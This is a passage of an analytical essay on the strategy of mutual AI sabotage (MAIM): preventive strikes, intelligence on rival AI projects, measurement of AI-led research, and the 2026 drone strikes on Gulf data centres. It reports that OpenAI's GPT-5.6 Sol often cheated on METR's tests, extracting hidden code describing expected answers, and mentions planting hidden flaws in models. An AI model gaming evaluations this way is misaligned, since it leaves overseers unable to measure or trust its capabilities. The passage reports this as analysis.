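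All these precautions make sense both for a state with something to hide and for one that is merely frightened. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's project is a real threat, and that a strike would have a 60% chance of working if it waited to learn the truth. It would strike now only if it put the chance of a real threat above 50%, so it waits. The rival fears an attack and starts building an underground data centre. This cuts a later strike's chance of success to 50%, which lowers the government's threshold for striking now to 40%. The government also thinks a state with a dangerous project would be twice as likely to build such a site as a state with a harmless one. That raises its estimate of the threat from 30% to about 46%, so it now prefers to strike.

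With only one of these changes, the government would still have waited, because 46% is below the old threshold of 50% and 30% is below the new threshold of 40%. By trying to protect itself, the rival made an attack more attractive, even if its project was harmless all along.

The danger comes mainly from protection that is still under construction. If the underground site were already finished and a strike had only a 30% chance of working both now and later, the government would have no reason to hurry. If the chance were below 20%, a strike would not be worthwhile. A well-protected project may be safer from attack than an exposed one, but its owner must first get through the months when everyone can see the protection being built.

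Secrecy can keep a rival from reacting to a project, but the ability to hide one can also endanger a state that has no project. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) found that when a state's investment in new military power is perfectly visible, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. When a state might invest undetected, it may be tempted to try to gain the new power before its rivals can stop it. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even if the state has not invested.

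This finding also gives some support to MAIM, because a closing window need not lead to an attack if the target can see the threat and visibly hold back. It is less reassuring about AI, because a rival would have to see what software is running inside a data centre as well as the building.

A target that expects an attack may itself strike first, perhaps against the rival's cyber units or its AI project. One side's preventive plan can therefore provoke a preemptive attack by the other. Powell traces both kinds of war to shifts in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent even if neither has built anything new.

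A first-strike advantage can rule out a peaceful deal. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Each can expect 60 from attacking first, so each needs at least 60 to stay at peace, but they have only 100 to share. If the attacker's chance were 55%, each would need only 45, and they could agree. Fearon, whose model this example follows, thinks the first situation is rare. He expects first-strike advantages mostly to make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

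### Access that can be lost

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its case for deterrence partly on means that states already have, such as cyberattacks. These often depend on covert access that a state has gained well in advance, for example by finding an unknown flaw in the target's software, stealing passwords or recruiting an employee. The access can disappear without warning. A routine update may close the flaw, the company may replace its servers or tighten its security against ordinary criminals, or the employee may change jobs.

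This creates a deadline independent of the rival's progress in AI. Suppose the government has an even chance of losing its access before it learns whether the threat is real, and that without access a strike would be only 30% likely to work. A later strike would then have an average success chance of 55%, and the threshold for striking now would fall from 100% to about 44%. A government that was 45% sure of the threat would strike now, even if the rival's project had not advanced at all.

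A government with several independent ways into a network would be under less pressure to strike early, since losing one would barely reduce its chances. It might also hesitate to use its access for sabotage, because the attack could expose its spies and leave it unable to see what the rival did next. States keep such access secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long it typically lasts inside AI projects. For the same reason, the target cannot know that an ordinary security upgrade might make a rival think this is its last chance to act.

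### The rush to deploy first

A state that fears falling behind can also act early without attacking anyone, by deploying its own AI system before it is safe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan (2025) modelled this as a race between two states. The first to deploy wins a prize if its system is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it is unsafe.

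Suppose that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The state that deploys first expects to gain 50 from the prize, lose 100 from the risk of catastrophe, and spend 10 on deployment, for a net loss of 60. If its rival deploys an equally risky system first, it gets no share of the prize and expects to lose 100. It therefore prefers deploying first to letting its rival do so, even though it expects a loss either way.

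Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change this. The state then expects to lose 960 if it deploys first and 1,000 if its rival does, so deploying first is still better by 40. The loss from the catastrophe cancels out because the state faces it either way. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

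The pressure increases if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a state believes its system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, its advantage from going first rises from 40 to 70 when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, and to 250 when the loss would be 2,000. The governments most worried about an AI disaster could then be the most eager to deploy first.

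Tan's result depends on assuming that if one state does not deploy, the other will. If neither deployed, both would avoid the loss. Suppose this outcome is worth 0 to each state and a government thinks its rival may hold back. With the original numbers and equally risky systems, waiting is better if the chance that the rival holds back is above 40%. If the catastrophe were a loss of 2,000, that threshold would fall to 4%. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal once mutual restraint is a real possibility. Tan replies that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating.

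According to an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the United States and China are already in the suicide region. Nobody can use the model to confirm this, because the value of the prize, the harm from a catastrophe and the chance that an advanced system would be safe are all unknown.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines the earlier decision of whether to speed up development at the expense of safety. In its model, exactly one of two countries develops AGI, and both incur a shared loss if either accelerates. If coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, a country that raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80% by accelerating alone increases its expected benefit by 24.

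If the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 40, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will also accelerate, because it will bear that cost either way. Two countries that don't want a race can therefore start one because each fears the other will accelerate.

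The rush to deploy and the threat of sabotage can make each other worse. A state that expects sabotage in six months has a reason to deploy in five, and a rival that sees it cutting corners has a reason to strike in four. Tan expects outside verification to reduce the pressure early in a race, because a state that knows its rival is far behind can spend more time on safety. But near the end, proof that the rival is about to finish could prompt the losing side to deploy whatever it has.

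### What the models leave out

The closing-window model fixes the cost of a strike, C, at 20. That might suit a covert cyberattack that slows a project for a few months, but a missile attack on a data centre could start a war. If a strike carried a 20% chance of a war that would add 100 to the cost, C would rise to 40, and the threshold for striking when there is no later chance would double to 50%. At a 60% chance of war, the threshold would reach 100%. A rival with secure nuclear forces could therefore discourage a large attack even if the window were closing.

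Because the target may retaliate, the pressure to act early applies mostly to the mildest forms of sabotage. The risk of retaliation can also create a deadline. Suppose covert sabotage, which would bring the government a loss of 20, will soon become impossible, but a physical attack, which would bring a loss of 40, would still work just as well. The government's threshold for acting now falls from 100% to 50%, even though its chance of success has not changed, because waiting could leave it with only the more dangerous option.

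The model also covers a single decision, while real governments deal with each other for years. A state may hold back now in the hope that its rival will do the same later, or because it expects others to remember an attack. Fearon points out that repeated dealings do less to discourage an attack when one side might permanently eliminate the other, because the loser could never punish the winner.

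Abraham and colleagues built this limit into a second version of their model, in which the countries choose a pace of development and keep to it until AGI arrives. Careful development can then last if it brings enough extra benefit before that point. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 10, the careful approach has to bring only about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, but 14 more if the chance is 50%. On these figures, cooperation becomes much harder to sustain as both sides come to believe that AGI is near.

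Leaders may also be more cautious than the model assumes. In the model, attacking does the same harm to the attacker whether or not the attack was needed, but a leader who starts a conflict over a harmless project could face blame at home and abroad. If a needless strike did twice as much harm to the attacker, the 25% threshold would rise to 40%. Levy describes how German leaders in 1914 wanted war to stop the growth of Russian power but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, so that it would look like the aggressor. Their wish to avoid blame affected how they went to war but did not prevent it.

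Fearon is cautious about how much preventive motives explain even in that case. Russia could not credibly promise to stay out of Austria's way in the Balkans once it was stronger, which made Berlin more willing to risk a war. But German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon thinks their fear of decline probably contributed to the war in combination with other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about whether the others would fight.

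## How much could a state know before it had to decide?

Whether a government should strike or wait depends on p, the probability that a rival's project is a real threat. Its intelligence services would have to estimate p by looking for signs of an intelligence recursion inside a foreign company's computers. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that they could not do this reliably enough for MAIM to be stable.

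The analysts could report a recursion that isn't happening (a false positive). Arnold imagines Americans who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. The analysts could also miss a real recursion (a false negative), perhaps because it relied on a new kind of model that would not show up in satellite images.

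Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The visible signs of AI progress may be unreliable, breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, many laboratories are working at once, and spying can itself cause conflict.

### What shows from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that the heat they give off makes them hard to build underground. Analysts can watch one being built, trace its chips through the supply chain and estimate how much electricity it uses. This tells them roughly how much computing a site could do, but not whether it is answering customers' questions, training a new model or running a recursion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI.

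Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure. Its developers partly credited algorithmic design. Arnold cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. He wants intelligence services to track algorithms, model designs, training data, talent and energy as well as hardware, but doubts that even a complete list would be enough.

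A site's total computing may reveal little about how it is being used, as a recent episode at OpenAI shows. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its new model Astra on 7 August because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, researchers' use of computing power on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total in the workloads OpenAI examined hardly changed. An outsider measuring only electricity would probably have noticed nothing. A company could presumably start a recursion in the same way, by reassigning chips it already had.

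Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than a superintelligence would be. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, according to the Modern War Institute. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave a comparable airborne trace. Even a spy with full access to a rival's computers might not learn what its leaders meant to do with the results, since the leaders might not have decided.

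### Many laboratories to watch

Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and several more in allied countries. Many have more than one site. He thinks spying is easier for China, because security at American companies is lax and American society is open. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, but several leading ones release models that anyone can download and study. A laboratory's current work may be well ahead of the models it has released, however.

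Spying on AI projects could also make a conflict more likely. An intruder who can see a project's progress can often copy its methods or damage it too, so a company that discovers the intrusion may not know the intruder's aim. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some espionage, although failed missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. Arnold doubts that both sides would be as tolerant if each believed the other's success would mean its own subordination. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information understating its progress. If its rival discovered this, even honest reassurances would lose much of their value.

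*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), finds this circular. A threat to sabotage any project that crosses a redline is effective only if the state can detect the crossing, but to detect it the state needs the inspections that the threat is meant to secure. Abecassis thinks the state might first have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, which would be closer to blackmail.

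### What one warning sign is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has begun a recursion. Its analysts watch for an indicator, perhaps that a group of leading researchers has suddenly stopped publishing. The indicator appears in 80% of cases with a recursion and 20% of cases without one. The table shows the expected results for 100 such situations.

| What the analysts have seen | Real recursions | Harmless projects | Chance of a recursion |
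|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| One indicator | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Two independent indicators | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| One indicator, but not the second | 1.6 | 14.4 | 10% |

One indicator raises the probability to 31%. This exceeds the 25% strike threshold for a government that expects no later chance to act, even though the alarm is false in 18 of the 26 cases. A second, equally good and independent indicator raises the probability to 64%. If the analysts look for the second indicator and don't find it, the probability falls back to 10%.

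With the losses used earlier (20 for a strike and 100 for a rival's decisive advantage), striking on the first indicator brings an expected loss of about 26 if the strike has an 80% chance of working. Waiting, and striking only if the second indicator appears, brings an expected loss of about 19 if the chance is still 80%. Waiting is therefore better unless the government expects the delay to cut that chance below 50%. In that case, it would do better to strike on the first indicator, even though that alarm is probably false.

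The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After one indicator, a government that began at 5% would reach only 17%, while one that began at 20% would reach 50%. Any starting estimate above about 8% would pass the 25% threshold after one indicator. Nobody has observed a recursion, so there is no record to base the starting estimate on. Two agencies in the same government could agree about what they had seen and still give opposite advice because they started from different estimates.

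Independent indicators may also be rare. A company building an ordinary data centre would both buy many chips and use more power, so seeing the two together is weaker evidence than two independent indicators would be. Suppose that, because of this overlap, the second indicator appears in 60% of the false alarms instead of 20%. Seeing both then raises the probability to only 37%, but analysts who overlooked the connection would report 64%. American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows how confident a government can become in a threat that does not exist.

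False alarms also add up over time. A government that checks once a month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. If it checks three laboratories separately, the chance is 84%. If two states each watch a single project in the other, there is a 71% chance that at least one of them gets a false alarm within a year. These figures assume that the errors are independent. The government could insist on alarms in two consecutive months, which would reduce the 46% to less than 3%, but this would delay its response by a month if the recursion were real. It would also help much less if the cause of the first error was still present at the second check.

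### The laboratories' own measurements

A foreign intelligence service might hope to steal a laboratory's own assessment of its progress, but in 2026 even people with privileged access found such assessments difficult to make. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases this estimate on the model's successes and failures at more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

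GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

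The upper end of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. A state whose spies stole only one of the estimates could panic if it was the highest or become complacent if it was the lowest.

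METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without its usual restrictions. It says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR also says the company's review changed none of them, but a rival government might not accept that without evidence.

Time horizons also measure what a model can do on test tasks, which is only indirectly related to how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show this speedup and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic has since published an index based on internal records such as Slack messages. The index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, rates work from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction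 while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude had reached that level for 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

OpenAI reports different measures. It counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour in its research organization, and found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Its researchers were running more experiments than before, but they also had more computing power. OpenAI calls such data easy to collect but "hard to interpret". Nobody can convert Anthropic's 26% into OpenAI's 3.1 workdays, or tell from the two figures which company is closer to a recursion.

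Each way of measuring has weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Surveying staff is not obviously better. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how employees used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

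The intelligence recursion is therefore an awkward redline. Abecassis quotes Hendrycks's example, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time, so fleet size no longer distinguishes a recursion from ordinary work. The difference is whether people still direct and check what the agents do. A company could remove that supervision one task at a time, without buying more chips or using more power. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state takes steps so small that none clearly justifies a response.

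A rival can at least see the trend in the published figures. But if the share of work led by AI rose from 26% to 60%, a foreign government would have to decide whether this was a step toward the redline or ordinary progress with humans still in charge, and even Anthropic's own managers might disagree.

### How fast a recursion might go

How much evidence a government could collect depends on how fast a recursion goes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect one to take months to years, which they think would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it. They attribute "days to weeks" to Abecassis, but that wording is theirs. He writes only that some people find it plausible that a recursion could go too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond.

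Suppose a government checks once a month, each check detects a real recursion 80% of the time, and leaders want two positive results before they act. If the recursion takes a year, they will almost certainly get both with months to spare. If it takes three months, they have about a 90% chance of getting both by the third check, but the recursion may be finished by then. If it takes three weeks, they will get one check at most. Persuading leaders and preparing the sabotage also take time. A government that fears a three-week recursion therefore has to act on the first sign or authorize an attack in advance.

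Nobody has seen a recursion, so both sides of this dispute are extrapolating. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its coding figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power will remain limited. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is evidence for a slow process as long as people remain involved, but a recursion would by definition remove the reviewers, leaving computing power as the main limit. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was but considered it a possible source of major strategic surprise.

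Oscar Delaney argues in an article for IAPS that sabotage is both useful and feasible only if AI progress is neither too fast nor too slow. China might not notice a fast American recursion in time, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, because China could keep up or steal the models. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China enough time, although an algorithmic breakthrough could still catch it by surprise.

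A slow recursion would not remove the problem entirely, because its start might be hard to identify. A government could have two years to act and spend most of that time debating whether the recursion had begun. Abecassis adds that the deployment of AI systems capable of a recursion is the last possible moment to respond, and that waiting until then leaves very little room for error. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this redline might be too close to superintelligence, and suggest that states could then use inspections to enforce earlier redlines with wider safety margins.

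### Accident or sabotage?

If a large training run fails, engineers in the state being watched may not know whether the cause was a software bug, faulty chips or an attack. Abecassis expects developers to notice most interference long before training ends, because they monitor a model's performance closely, but thinks they could miss the damage at first. Once they noticed it, they could go back to a saved copy from before the attack, if they knew when it had started.

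Suppose a government believes there is a 10% chance that a rival is sabotaging its main AI project, and that a training run fails 60% of the time under sabotage and 20% of the time without it. After one failure, the probability of sabotage rises to 25%. A government that started at 30% would now put it at 56% and might already be preparing to retaliate. Three failures in a row would take the first government from 10% to 75% if the failures were independent, but a single undiscovered bug could cause all three.

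A rival could create similar doubts without damaging anything. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive military work. Disproving such a claim could take a long time, because engineers would be searching for a flaw that might not exist.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out. This may be true when the state is deciding whether to start a project, but once the project is under way, the same expectation will make it quicker to blame a rival for an ordinary accident. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), also notes that states could keep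 many attacks covert, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. Covert attacks are harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

An attacker would also need to know whether its sabotage had stopped the project, and its evidence would be as poor as it was before the attack. If it saw the data centre still using power, it might attack again, even if the engineers had switched to other work.

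### Is the uncertain period the main danger?

In a paper for the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst and may prefer to strike before they fall behind. Kreps points to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to count than missiles, and the private companies that develop much of it may act in ways their governments did not intend.

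Kreps concludes that moving to AGI quickly and openly could be safer than moving slowly and secretly. She also thinks AGI could help governments simulate how a rival might interpret sanctions or a blockade before they try either. The false-alarm figures give some support to her argument for speed. A government that checks one project monthly has a 46% chance of a false alarm in one year and a 95% chance over five, so ending the uncertainty sooner would leave fewer occasions for a mistaken strike.

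Kreps's case depends on "a moderate level of transparency", meaning that governments and rival companies can follow test results, the scale of training and similar signals. METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol are a problem for this assumption, because test results were among the signals that became hard to interpret as the model improved. Kreps recognizes that states may not want to be open, since one that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could be at a disadvantage. She hopes they will proceed in small, verifiable steps. If they went faster without becoming more open, the period of uncertainty would be shorter, but leaders would have less time to check each alarm.

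Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, considers speed itself a danger. He argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will become more serious as AI improves. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it comes close to meeting that goal, the uncertain period could be much shorter than Kreps assumed and lack the openness she thought would make a short period safe.

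The arrival of AGI might not end the uncertainty either. The Modern War Institute expects people to recognize it gradually, and perhaps only some time after it arrives, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. However, the institute's article also notes that, with nuclear forces, uncertainty can reduce the temptation to strike first. The same applies to AI projects. If a government doubted that it had found all the important data centres and put a strike's chance of success at 40% instead of 80%, its threshold for attacking would rise from 25% to 50%, and the 31% probability that follows from a single indicator would no longer justify an attack.

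## Can a threat of sabotage deter without being carried out early?

MAIM would work best if nobody had to carry out the sabotage. For the threat alone to deter, a government considering a bid for superintelligence would have to believe that its rivals would attack the project, that the attack would probably succeed, and that it could avoid the attack by holding back. Critics have questioned all three assumptions, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to many of these critics in September 2025.

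### Does halting cost as much as being sabotaged?

A threat gives a state a reason to comply only if compliance leaves it better off than defiance. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that MAIM would meet this condition. In their view, a state that halts its AI development loses its programme and so bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". It might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

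Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 to a state, the remaining work costs 10, and sabotage has an 80% chance of ending the project. Halting is worth 0. If the state carries on, it has a 20% chance of gaining 100 and must spend 10 either way, so it expects to gain 10 and carries on. To deter it, its rivals would need sabotage that worked more than 90% of the time, or they would have to do some further harm. Extra harm of 13 with each successful attack would be enough, but if the project were worth 1,000, the extra harm would have to be about 240.

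David Abecassis of MIRI describes this as a drift from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the state regret the action even if it succeeds. He thinks the prize of world dominance is too large for denial alone to deter a determined state, so its rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. He adds that cautious leaders might still abandon a project that would probably fail, even if the gamble looked favourable on average.

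Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection and reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. They want states to threaten sabotage in response to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state could then comply by changing how it does research, without giving up its programme.

Suppose a recursion is worth 100 to a state and slower, human-led research is worth 60. Without any threat, the state chooses the recursion. If its rivals would end a recursion 80% of the time but human-led research only 10% of the time, the recursion is worth 20 on average and the slower research 54. The state then chooses the slower research, so its rivals don't have to sabotage a recursion.

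This is a good answer to the RAND objection, but it depends on rivals sparing the slower method. If they could not tell the two methods apart and stopped either one 80% of the time, the slower method would be worth only 12, and the state would return to the recursion. To deter, a threat of sabotage therefore needs a believable promise to leave a compliant state alone. That promise is hard to believe from a government that hides its sabotage operations and cannot easily see which method its rival is using.

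Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a defiant state to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave it less for research. If it hardened its facilities anyway and refused to negotiate, they write, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". They are right about the expense, but their inference about the state's intentions is doubtful, because a frightened state with a harmless project has the same reason to protect it.

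*Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that mutual deterrence could do more than change the two sides' methods, because both would slow down together instead of speeding up. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, however, Abecassis reports that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both continued their AI work at a reduced pace. He cautions that the sample is small.

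### Could anyone disable a superpower's AI programme?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM's basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and that cyberattacks alone might not be enough.

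Abecassis uses Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, to judge what a cyberattack on hardware might achieve. Stuxnet was successful by the standards of such attacks, but it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across different organizations and types of equipment, and engineers could stop an attack from spreading by switching off the power. Since developers could also recover from an attack on a training run, Abecassis concludes that sabotage would probably delay a project without preventing it.

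Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI programmes much more exposed. They point to the data centres themselves, the companies' lax security, and supply chains for advanced chips, which powerful states could block "for months or years". People are also vulnerable, and in his article for IAPS, Delaney includes repeated assassinations of leading researchers among the actions China might take. His list ranges from cyberattacks and hired criminals cutting fibre-optic cables to missile strikes and, at the extreme, a high-altitude nuclear explosion that would wreck electronics across the United States.

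Part of this disagreement is about what sabotage needs to achieve. Suppose a project would take 12 months with all its computing power, and its speed is proportional to its computing power. Losing 11% would delay it by about six weeks, losing 20% by three months, and losing half by a year. None of these attacks would stop the project. But if the state running it were only three months ahead of its rival, losing 20% would erase its lead.

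An attacker might therefore need to hit far fewer than the hundreds of targets Mazarr has in mind, especially if a few sites held much of the computing power. However, the attacked state could reassign chips from ordinary commercial work, which might shorten the delay. It would also start repairs, and the attacker would have to strike again to keep it from regaining its lead. Blocking the supply of chips would not affect those already installed.

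A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model as sabotage because it also narrows the gap between rivals. Theft could make racing less worthwhile without destroying anything, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current American model. Delaney notes that China might still fall behind with the same model because it has fewer chips to run it on.

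A state also has to be willing to carry out its threat. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and that it would be even more reluctant to fire missiles at a data centre. A threat of mild sabotage is more credible, but mild sabotage does less damage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-assisted monitoring may also make projects resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable".

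### The strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

Until 2026 the debate had no example of a military attack on large data centres. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, when it exploded nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that, according to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, these were the first confirmed military attacks on a cloud provider of this size. The attacks knocked out two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region. Each zone is a cluster of one or more data centres, and customers use several zones so that they can keep working if one fails.

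The strikes caused structural damage, but much of the harm came indirectly, from water released by the fire-suppression systems, which damaged equipment, and from the loss of power. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted AWS as expecting a "prolonged" recovery. Iran struck again in the following weeks, and disruption to a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. AWS then estimated that restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

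Some of the losses were permanent. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the three UAE zones. Customers lost any data they had stored only there. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

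These events support the claim that data centres are fragile. A few strikes disabled commercial sites for much longer than the three-month gap between the two states in the example above. The damage in Bahrain also exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. A state that had concentrated an AI project in one such region could have lost its lead because of a similar attack.

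Iran's strikes on commercial sites are much weaker evidence that a state could stop a superpower's programme. Those sites were in small countries within range of Iran's drones, and Iran could strike them again during a war. An attacker would find it much harder to do the same to dozens of sites across the United States or China. Most AWS customers had also moved their work to other regions before Bahrain went offline. An AI developer would presumably keep copies of its models in several places, so it would lose computing power and time but not necessarily its results.

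Amazon has plenty of capacity elsewhere. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026. A government that considered its AI project vital could probably also take over some commercial computing power.

Iran was also already at war when it attacked, so its willingness to strike reveals little about whether China or the United States would start a conflict over an AI project. The affected governments are now considering better protection. The UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and may disperse the facilities or put some underground, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. If the UAE or others can cool underground sites affordably, strikes like Iran's will become less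 effective.

### Precise limits or deliberate ambiguity?

Critics also object that MAIM lacks redlines clear enough for a rival to obey. Hendrycks answered "It would depend" when a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable redline and that deterrence does not always need a precise one. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test the threshold. Laws also constrain people even when they use undefined words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would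 get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire.

The power-grid example also counts against MAIM, because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American threat as a reason China might not dare to sabotage AI projects. If an ambiguous threat can protect power stations, it may protect data centres too. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for unrelated reasons.

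Suppose a project's progress is measured from 0 to 100, where 100 is a completed bid for dominance. A state could announce that it will attack any project that passes 60. Or it could let its rival know only that the limit is between 40 and 80, with every point equally likely. A cautious rival that accepts a 10% risk of attack would then stop at 44, so ambiguity would hold it back more than the precise limit would. But a bolder rival that accepts a 50% risk would go to 60, which it could have reached without being attacked under the precise limit.

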